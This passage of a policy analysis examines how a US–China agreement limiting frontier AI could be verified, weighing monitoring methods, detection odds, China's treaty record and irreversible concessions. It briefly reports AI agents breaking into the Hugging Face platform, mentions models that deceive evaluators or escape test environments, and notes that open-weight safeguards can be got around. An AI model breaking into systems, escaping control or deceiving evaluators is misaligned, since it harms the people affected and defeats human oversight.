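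An agreement could also allow large training runs only if countries declare them in advance and accept monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers such a deal between the United States and China. The deal would give less protection than a ceiling, but Daley thinks it could still appeal to both governments if neither is confident that a temporary lead would last.

### Which checks work now

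*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared computing work is what it claims and that the country isn't doing more in secret. The paper describes six layers of checks: security functions inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement alone, but none is complete yet.

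The table shows roughly how ready the main checks are. It combines this work with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
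| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of forbidden work | Little preparation needed; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use now, but hard to share |
| Timed signals between chips and known servers | Roughly where a chip is | About a year |
| Devices attached to chips or networks | Whether declared work matches actual work | Several years of development |
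| Computing meters inside chips | How much computation a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from a single analysis, and find that smaller sites are much harder to detect. A ceiling on training compute is therefore easier to verify if it is set high. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so any site that could realistically break a ceiling at that level would be large enough for satellites to find. Enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to find much smaller sites.

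Tracking chip sales is another way to verify compliance. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips could stay unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

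A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely by timing the chip's response to a message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

Inspection visits require trained staff but no new technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, already struggles to check where American chips go. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking. Legislators who doubt the chip counts could vote for a larger inspection budget whether or not the government reaches an agreement with China.

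Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how they are being used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and the time of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would not have to hand over the data at the time, but could later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The records would provide evidence for further checks, but would not alone prove that the work was permitted.

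Estimates of how long such tools will take depend on whether they require new chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Under one of their schemes, two countries would install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both trust to analyse sensitive records. Meters inside new chips would take between five and a half and eight years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, because the new chips would have to replace the old ones. For AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" in five years.

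These estimates assume that governments want the tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, assumes substantial political will for cooperation. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and in need of testing. If domestic opponents block verification research now, perhaps because they dislike the idea of a treaty, any later agreement is more likely to be hard to verify.

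### How much detection a deal needs

The value of a check depends on how likely cheating is and how much harm undetected cheating would do. Suppose a legislator assigns a value of 0 to having no agreement and +10 to an agreement that the United States and China both keep. If China cheats and the United States finds out early, the value is −5, because the United States has lost some time but can respond. If nobody notices the cheating, the value is −30.

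If *c* is the chance that China cheats and *d* is the chance of catching the cheating early, the agreement's average value is

10 × (1 − *c*) − 5 × *c* × *d* − 30 × *c* × (1 − *d*)

With a 30 percent chance of cheating, this comes to −2 + 7.5*d*, so the agreement is worth accepting if the chance of detection exceeds about 27 percent. With a 50 percent chance of cheating, it comes to −10 + 12.5*d*, and the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent.

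| Chance that China cheats | Chance of early detection needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 30% | 27% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 70% | No level is enough |

Verification changes the legislator's decision only in the middle of this range, between 25 and about 67 percent. Below 25 percent, the legislator would accept the deal without any checks. Above about 67 percent, the legislator would reject it even if cheating were certain to be detected, because they expect to lose time to cheating too often.

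"Early" means soon enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other, and that this time may be short if a country can lose its lead quickly. Daley makes the same point about a system that discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. If checks find 80 percent of violations but half of those too late, *d* is only 40 percent. That is still enough for the legislator who puts the chance of cheating at 30 percent, but not for the one who puts it at 40 percent.

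Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI agreement. Ansari found no published study of how often even power monitoring, one of the simplest checks, would raise a false alarm. Two senators with the same briefing could therefore reasonably reach different estimates.

### Criticism that identifies a gap

Suppose a draft agreement gives a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating early. A senator who puts the chance of cheating at 30 percent values the agreement at +2.5 and votes yes. Another senator, who puts the chance of cheating at 50 percent, values the agreement at −2.5 and votes no.

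The sceptical senator might point out that the draft includes no interviews with laboratory staff. If interviews would catch half of the violations that the other checks miss, adding them raises detection to 80 percent. The supporter's value rises from +2.5 to +4 and the sceptic's rises to zero, so a small further improvement would also win the sceptic's vote. Better detection may discourage cheating too, which would raise both values more. In this example, criticism improves the terms and makes ratification more likely, which the Schelling conjecture alone would not predict.

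The same senator could instead say that China never keeps its word. If this persuades colleagues to raise their estimate of the chance that China will cheat from 30 to 50 percent, the draft would need an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating to satisfy them, and they would be no closer to knowing how to achieve that. Chinese negotiators can respond to a demand for interviews, but they can't offer a clause that would answer a charge about their country's character.

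The charge that China would probably cheat might still be true, and if the evidence supported it, a senator would be right to tell colleagues. But the charge needs its own evidence, separate from the argument about whether compliance can be checked. The two claims are often made together. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying of a possible AI agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The first half is about whether China would cheat (*c*), and the second is about whether cheating would be detected (*d*). The second half is too sweeping, because governments can already find large data centres and inspect declared ones, but it is close to right for military uses and for what the chips are computing. Calls for verification, such as those senators made during the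 2026 talks, are most useful when they specify which of these gaps has to be closed.

Even specific criticism can harm negotiations. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of concealment as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised how difficult concealment would be. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

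Daley expects similar arguments over AI, and thinks some objections will expose real defects while others will be "killer amendments" in technical language. One way to tell them apart is to ask critics what level of detection would be enough, since a senator who opposes any agreement will probably find a new gap each time negotiators close one.

More access also carries a risk, because inspection would be mutual. If Americans examined computing records in a Chinese data centre, Chinese inspectors would want to do the same in Virginia. They could learn how quickly the United States can mobilise computing power, or how a leading laboratory organises its research. American security agencies would want to restrict access to prevent this, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents could cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In Daley's view, better AI analysis may make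 this worse, because it helps inspectors extract secrets from the same data that proves compliance.

Critics are most likely to improve an agreement when they ask for checks that reveal a lot about compliance and little else. Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspections and timed location signals as highly effective at showing where chips are, but they rate only inspections as invasive. If a senator asked for location signals on every exported chip, both countries could accept that more easily than hundreds of inspections. There may be no equally unintrusive way to check what the chips compute until the newer tools are ready.

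### China's record of keeping agreements

A legislator's estimate of *c* will depend partly on how China has behaved under other agreements, and people read that record very differently.

American critics argue that an AI treaty would bind the United States more tightly than China, because US courts would hold American companies to it while the Chinese government could ignore or even arrange violations by its own companies. They can point to the pledge that Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer intrusions from China around that time, but the decline had begun before the pledge, and by 2018 a senior US official was saying that China had broken it. Critics can also point to the 2020 trade deal with the first Trump administration, under which China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports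 it had promised to buy over two years.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The accusation is evidence of distrust, and perhaps of what Chinese firms will do to catch up, but it does not show that China broke an AI agreement, because no agreement prohibited the copying.

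Defenders of China's record point to other cases. China has usually changed its rules after losing disputes at the World Trade Organization, although the US government says it has evaded the spirit of its commitments there. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has announced no test since, though it has not ratified it. The United States has accused it of small secret tests, which China denies. Chinese officials can also reply that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

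China's violation of its agreement to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, is a more informative precedent than most because it involved private companies and outside monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising for several years, and they later used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. China's promise had not been enough to control its manufacturers, but the country returned to compliance after the violation was detected from abroad. The violation had lasted for years before anyone reported it. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but if a country secretly broke an AI agreement for that long, the lead it gained might already have done its damage.

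The US-China trade deal failed because it gave American officials few good ways to make China buy more, even though they could see from monthly statistics that purchases were falling short. The pandemic explained some of the shortfall. Detecting a breach helps only if the other side expects a response, so Daley wants both governments to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond to one.

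The hacking pledge is probably the closest parallel to a limit on AI. It covered secret conduct with a large commercial payoff, some of it by contractors the government could disown, and it had no inspections. It gives legislators good reason to doubt an AI agreement that relies on China's word. It is much weaker evidence of how China would behave if violations were likely to be discovered within weeks.

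### What legislators cannot discuss in public

Some of the best evidence about monitoring is secret. During the Iranian revolution in 1979, the United States lost two listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests. John Glenn, a Democratic senator and former astronaut, would not support SALT II until the country could replace the lost capability. The United States later monitored Soviet tests from stations in western China, but the public did not learn about the stations until 1981. Voters following the debate over SALT II therefore could not have known how good the replacements would be.

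An AI agreement would raise the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres than open research suggests. If a senator claims in public that China could hide a site of a certain size, officials who know they could find it cannot say so without revealing how. Officials can also exaggerate what they can detect, and outside experts will struggle to prove them wrong.

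Few legislators could judge the evidence even if they saw all of it. In the nuclear debates they could rely on a well-informed colleague such as Sam Nunn, but Congress has few members with a comparable reputation on AI. Outside Congress, many people who understand frontier training work for the companies that an agreement would restrict. Others belong to organisations with a declared position, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When company leaders ask for verification tools, some senators will take this as expert advice, and others will suspect that large developers want rules their smaller competitors can't afford.

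Daley proposes testing doubts about verification before governments fix their positions. A panel with security clearance, or one that both countries trust, would study what each check can detect and what secrets it would reveal. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. A group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban over two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also recommend developing verification tools in ways that both countries can trust. A joint panel might reassure Beijing more than it would reassure a hawkish senator, who may discount its findings because Chinese experts helped write them.

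The case for private advice is stronger on verification, because a senator with clearance can describe a gap precisely to American negotiators without revealing it to China. But if the senator says nothing in public, voters cannot tell whether anyone fixed the gap. The senator could state publicly what the checks must achieve, such as finding any large undeclared training run before it finishes, and discuss the methods in closed committee sessions. China would then know the condition for the senator's vote, and colleagues could later ask the committee whether the agreement met it.

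### Binding the companies

Governments would sign an AI agreement, but private companies train most of the systems it would cover. These companies would have to count their chips, keep records, admit inspectors and sometimes stop work worth billions of dollars. A US president who cannot require them to do this has little to offer China in return for its promises.

In 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It sets out four layers of controls and audits that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in it legally compels the companies to change their behaviour. The article contrasts it with the agreements the US government makes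 with companies when a foreign investment raises security concerns. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

An executive order can impose firm requirements, but it doesn't necessarily last. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to report large training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reports would have been hard to check anyway. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

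China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland. Some of the rules require security assessments before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. A newer Chinese framework names risks such as models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, but it is only guidance. Neither Chinese nor American rules give an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during training, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Both governments would probably need new rules to implement a limit on training, and an American president may need votes for them from senators who disliked the agreement.

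Opponents of a treaty can weaken its verification after failing to defeat it, as critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention did in the United States. Some of these critics had complained that other countries would cheat. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law requiring chemical companies to make declarations and accept inspections until October 1998. International inspectors could not begin visiting American industrial plants until 2000. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Arms control specialists worried that other countries would claim the same exemptions.

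The United States took more than ten years to bring one nuclear inspection agreement into force. In 1998 it signed a protocol giving the International Atomic Energy Agency more access to its civilian nuclear sites. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of most AI agreements.

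A foreign government that expects such delays has good reason to hold back its concessions until the American law is in place. The president could reduce this problem by asking Congress to pass the law before signature, with its duties taking effect only if China adopts equivalent ones. The opposition would then have to state its demands while negotiators could still change the text, and China could see what American companies would have to do. But a failed vote would expose the weakness of the American offer during the talks.

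Even modest agreements depend on private companies. In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Straits Times reports doubts about the system because private companies were not involved. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar incident threatened Chinese networks, the US government could warn Beijing only if the company involved discovered the problem and reported it in time. Congress would have to pass a law to require such reports and penalize delays.

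## Steps in an AI agreement that cannot be undone

An opposition deciding whether to speak up during talks needs to know which of the proposed steps its country could reverse. Either government could stop using an incident channel between the United States and China if it proved useless, but the United States could not take back what Chinese inspectors had learned about how a leading American laboratory trains its models.

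### Three classes of steps

| | What an agreement might require | What an agreement might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | An incident channel; a short pause in a training run | A forbidden training run that has only just begun |
| Costly to reverse | Dismantling computing capacity; giving up a lead | A rush to build more computing capacity |
| Impossible to reverse | Sharing technical knowledge | Publication of a dangerous model's weights; an AI system that escapes human control |

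A company can pause a training run by saving the model and resuming later. It loses only time, but if the pause is long, it may also lose its lead and never regain it. A country can rebuild a data centre it has dismantled, though it may need years to get the chips and electricity. Negotiators can sometimes choose a more reversible version of a step, such as storing chips under seal instead of destroying them. Iran did this with most of the centrifuges it removed under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

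A new AI agreement could restrict later models, but it could not recall model weights that developers have already published. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, downloaded the weights of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The developer, Z.ai, cannot take back that copy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Moonshot and Mistral have since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

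If an AI system escapes human control, people might still find and shut down every copy. If they can't, no later agreement would help. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

Hawks tend to worry about what an agreement would require, because a bad concession may be permanent. Supporters tend to worry about the harm it would prevent, which may also be permanent, so a senator who votes no as a precaution still risks lasting harm.

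### Why lasting deals take longer to agree

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) finds that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Many political scientists had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because a cheater has more to lose.

In Fearon's model, two governments would each accept either of two deals, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once they have a deal, either can gain by cheating until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good. If the deal will last for decades, each government gains much more from getting the terms it prefers, so both hold out longer.

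Suppose a government scores −5 points a year with no deal, 0 under the deal it likes less, 1 under the deal it prefers, and 2 while it cheats unnoticed. The first three numbers come from one of Fearon's examples. If the governments don't settle immediately, they spend on average a tenth of the deal's expected life holding out for the deal they prefer. A government gains nothing by cheating if the other side would notice within about 1.25 times the deal's expected life.

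| Expected life of the deal | Average time spent holding out | Cheating must come to light within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 2 years | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 18 days | 7.5 months |

An AI agreement that everyone expects new technology to make obsolete in six months would be quick to negotiate, but violations would have to be detected soon after they occur. An irreversible concession is more like a ten-year deal. The country that makes it will live with the result indefinitely, so both sides have reason to hold out for better terms. Senators who demand permanent limits may prolong the talks for the same reason.

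The delay depends on some of Fearon's assumptions. Models usually predict immediate agreement when there are many possible compromises and full information, but long standoffs can return when information is incomplete. Fearon also suggests that leaders may struggle to make compromise offers because they have to build agreement at home for each one. A divided opposition could make this harder, so that the talks depend more on which side can hold out longer.

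In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He wrote that America's greater potential was a power that "should not be cheaply relinquished", which Fearon reads as an argument for holding out. Donald Trump reasoned similarly after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

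Holding out makes sense if the lead will last. Dulles was right about the Soviet economy in the very long run, but by 1972 the United States had accepted a Soviet advantage in the number of missiles. A country with an AI lead of only months has much less time to find out whether waiting was a mistake.

Fearon also expects little serious bargaining when neither side thinks it could detect cheating. Governments will then discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. He finds that American arms control bargaining in the 1950s was mostly for show. Serious talks came in 1963, over a ban on the kinds of nuclear test each side could detect by itself. The modest US–China incident channel fits this pattern, but a president who doesn't want to slow AI development would explain it equally well.

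### Why shifting power makes promises hard to believe

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how two governments can fail to agree even when neither is lying and both would gain from a deal. This can happen when one side expects to become much stronger, because it cannot commit itself not to use its new strength.

For example, suppose the United States and China divide 100 points of benefit each year for ten years. China could force a confrontation now and get an average of 45 points a year, minus a one-time loss of 100 points from the damage, for a total of 350. If it waits, the United States will have a much more powerful AI system within a year, and China will then have to accept 20 points a year.

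Both countries would do better under a steady division that gave China 40 points a year than in a confrontation. China would get 400 points in total instead of 350, and the United States 600 instead of 450. But after the first year the United States could cut China's share to 20, and China would have to accept it. Even if the United States gave China all 100 points in the first year, China would expect a total of only 280, so it prefers the confrontation. In Fearon's article the confrontation is a war, but it could also be sabotage or a crash programme to catch up.

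A longer future makes this problem worse. Over two years instead of ten, China could do better by waiting, which could bring it as much as 120 points, than through the confrontation, which would leave it with −10. The political scientist Tingley also argues that a side that expects to weaken has more reason to fight the more it values the future.

Some concessions themselves shift power from one side to the other. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) shows that preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over such concessions all involve much the same commitment problem. Closing data centres or sharing training methods could similarly strengthen the other side before the next negotiation.

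*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country building this alone would gain a decisive advantage. If it did, other countries could no longer punish it for breaking earlier promises. Governments normally deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind, but Fearon points out that this fails when cheating could permanently eliminate the victim.

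How far this applies depends on how large and sudden the advantage would be. If rivals kept their nuclear weapons and most of their economic strength, they could still severely punish a country that broke its promise. The article suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. That might reassure rivals, but only if they could check how the systems behave.

### How long a lead would survive cheating

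American hawks similarly fear that the United States would stop while China carried on in secret, and that China's promises could not be relied on once it was ahead.

If the United States is *L* months ahead and pauses while China cheats by continuing at the pace American developers had kept, the lead is gone after *L* months. Checks have to expose the cheating early enough for American companies to restart before then. The table assumes that detection takes four months and restarting takes one.

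| American lead at the start | Lead left if China matches the earlier American pace | Lead left if China goes half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 13 months | 15.5 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| 3 months | China is 2 months ahead | Half a month |

A secret programme might well be slower because it has to use hidden or scattered chips, but it might also be faster because copying a known result is usually easier than being first.

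A lead can also shrink without any agreement. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by training on the output of American models without permission, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Critics can fairly blame an agreement only for the loss of months of lead that the country would otherwise have kept. If American models stayed available during a pause, rivals could also keep training on their output unless the agreement forbade it.

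### How large the American lead is

After Xi's visit, Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News reports no measurement behind this figure. Other officials and experts have given shorter estimates, though they may not all have had the same thing in mind:

- Trump's own adviser David Sacks put Chinese models three to six months behind in June 2025.
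- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said six months in January 2026.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model after roughly six to 18 months.
- Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, estimated a lead of about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

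The first three estimates appear in PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, which also reports that the United States has a commanding lead in the quality and quantity of its AI chips. Someone thinking mainly about chips could reasonably give a longer estimate than someone comparing finished models.

Test-based estimates measure how long ago an American company released a model that did equally well. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while the developer's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some private ones. Developers can choose which results to report, and public test questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* similarly finds that models with published weights trail the best closed models by eight to ten months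 on private tests but only four to six on public ones.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In cyber tasks, it matched a model from February 2026, a gap of about four months. In July, British and American government testers found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the latest frontier models in cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The size of the American lead therefore depends on both the task and the model.

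Other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo is American, so this gap is not the same as the one between China and the United States.

In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) explains that the comparison uses scores from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Converting the difference in scores into months requires knowing how quickly the scores are rising.

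These tests cover only models that outsiders can use. A security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) says China has models it has not released, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than measured. The article also argues that armed forces need years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months may matter little militarily.

For models that outsiders can test, an American lead of roughly three to eight months seems more realistic than a year or more. If the lead is three months and China keeps up the earlier American pace, the checks in the table would come too late. A president who believes the lead is 18 months may accept slow inspections that would be dangerous if the tests are accurate. The president may also refuse to negotiate, expecting an advantage that could be gone before the next round of talks.

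### When criticism is worth a delay

Suppose a draft would require each country to share technical details of how its companies train models. Critics think the United States would permanently lose 30 points because of this clause. If there is a 40 percent chance that they are right, and a two-month review would settle the question, the review saves an average of 12 points (40 percent of 30).

If the United States could instead reverse the step later at a loss of 5 points, the review would save only 2 points. The government could sign first and hold the review afterwards. Criticism is therefore most valuable, and much more urgent, before a concession that the country cannot take back.

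Delay may also have irreversible consequences. Suppose an AI disaster would lose the country 1,000 points, and each month under the agreement would lower the chance of one by 0.25 percentage points. Waiting two months for the review then loses 5 points on average, so the review is still worth holding. If each month would lower the chance by 1 percentage point, waiting loses 20 points on average, and the country should sign with the doubtful clause. The two choices are equal at 0.6 percentage points a month.

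Nobody can measure the risk of such a disaster that precisely. Two senators could agree about the flaw in the clause and still disagree about whether to delay, because one thinks the danger is near and the other doesn't. But the government can often avoid the choice by bringing the reversible parts into force immediately and waiting to share technical details until the review is over.

If the opposition stays silent until negotiators have produced a text, it gives up little as long as it can still stop the irreversible steps afterwards, but it gives up a great deal if the president can share technical knowledge immediately under a political commitment. Before the talks get that far, the opposition could publicly ask that no irreversible step take effect until Congress has reviewed it. Because this demand concerns timing, China would learn very little from it about which terms the opposition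 would accept.

### Phased steps

Concessions that shift power are less of a problem when they can be split into small parts. Fearon notes that bargaining over territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change a country's military chances. Two countries could open their data centres to inspectors a few at a time, so that neither gains much if the process stops halfway.

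Dividing an agreement into phases can also win over a sceptic. In the previous section's example, a senator who put the chance of cheating at 50 percent, with a 60 percent chance of early detection, valued the deal at −2.5 and voted no.

Suppose the first phase carries a fifth of the gains and losses, and the rest goes ahead only if inspectors find no cheating. If China would start any cheating immediately, the checks stop 30 out of 100 such agreements after the first phase. Of the 70 that continue, China is keeping 50 and secretly breaking 20. The chance of cheating among those that continue is therefore about 29 percent, down from 50 percent at the start. The whole plan is worth about +1.1 points to the senator, who can now vote yes.

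A more patient cheater would comply at first and wait until the larger phase to cheat. The plan would then be worth 0, which is better than −2.5 but not enough to win the vote. Phases also do not help with a concession that cannot be divided. For example, a developer that published one tenth of a model's weights as a trial would learn little about what would happen if it published the rest.

### Expiry dates

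An expiry date lets sceptics accept terms they would reject if they were permanent. This may have helped the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union, whose unequal missile totals were to last only five years.

Fearon's model suggests another advantage, that governments have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon lapse. In theory, a known end date could undermine cooperation, because cheating in the last days brings no punishment, and each side might then cheat earlier to get ahead of the other. Fearon gives this little weight, since the effect can disappear if the sides are unsure exactly when the end will come. Even so, companies that knew when a cap on training runs would end could stockpile chips and prepare large runs to start the next day. If a review could extend the cap, they would be less able to plan for its end.

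Opponents of an agreement may welcome or resist an expiry date, depending on whose obligations expire. Senators who dislike limits on American companies may want those limits to lapse, but Senator Dan Coats wanted the limits on Iran to be permanent. An AI agreement would limit both countries, so a single expiry date could reassure some opponents and alarm others.

### Automatic restoration and easy exit

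An agreement can also end a concession automatically if the other side breaks its promises. Under the 2015 Iran agreement, a complaint could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia could not block their return with a veto. An AI agreement could similarly restore export controls, or let companies resume training, if China refused an inspection.

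Restoring permissions does not restore everything lost in the meantime. If American companies resume after five months, they will still have lost five months of training. They would need to keep their staff, chips and saved models ready during the pause, and they might object to paying for capacity they weren't allowed to use. Restoring permissions also cannot take back what the other side has already learned.

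The usual objection to easy exit is that it weakens an agreement. Suppose China would lose 10 points immediately by admitting inspectors and gain 2 points for every month the agreement lasted, so that it would need five months to break even. If the United States can leave for any reason with one month's notice, China can count on only 2 points and may refuse to sign. In Fearon's model, halving the expected life of a deal also halves the time within which cheating must be detected.

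However, both sides comply in that model because a breach would end cooperation. An agreement could therefore require six months' notice from a country that wants to leave, but let a country suspend its obligations immediately after a proven breach by the other side. China could then count on 12 points if it complied, and a sceptical senator would know that the United States did not have to keep following the agreement for six months while China cheated.

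The governments would still have to agree on who decides whether someone has breached the agreement. If the US president could decide alone, China would fear that a new administration might invent a breach to leave. If a joint committee had to agree, China could block the finding. The Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring sanctions let one government act without the others' consent, but after it was used, governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were back in force.

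## What US legislators said and did during the 2026 US–China AI talks

In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel but on little else about AI, and neither accepted visits by inspectors or limits on what companies could train. On the eve of the Washington summit, Democratic senators asked Trump for a more ambitious AI agreement, and their leader attacked him the same day for letting China have advanced chips.

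### Beijing and Washington

On 15 May, on the way home from two days in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When a reporter asked what kind, he said the standard ones (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Wire China lists three AI topics that American media had reported for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list.

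Trump and Xi also discussed the H200, an older Nvidia chip that the United States lets China buy under licence. There were few buyers, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes the reported lack of shipments to the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions on purchases.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first official AI talks of Trump's second term were planned for September. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York to set up the dialogue. Bessent also proposed the plan for incident notifications. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful'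 China talks on AI, trade*.

The leaders endorsed both ideas at the White House on 24 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted by The Korea Times, said another exchange under the dialogue would take place by November. It also used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

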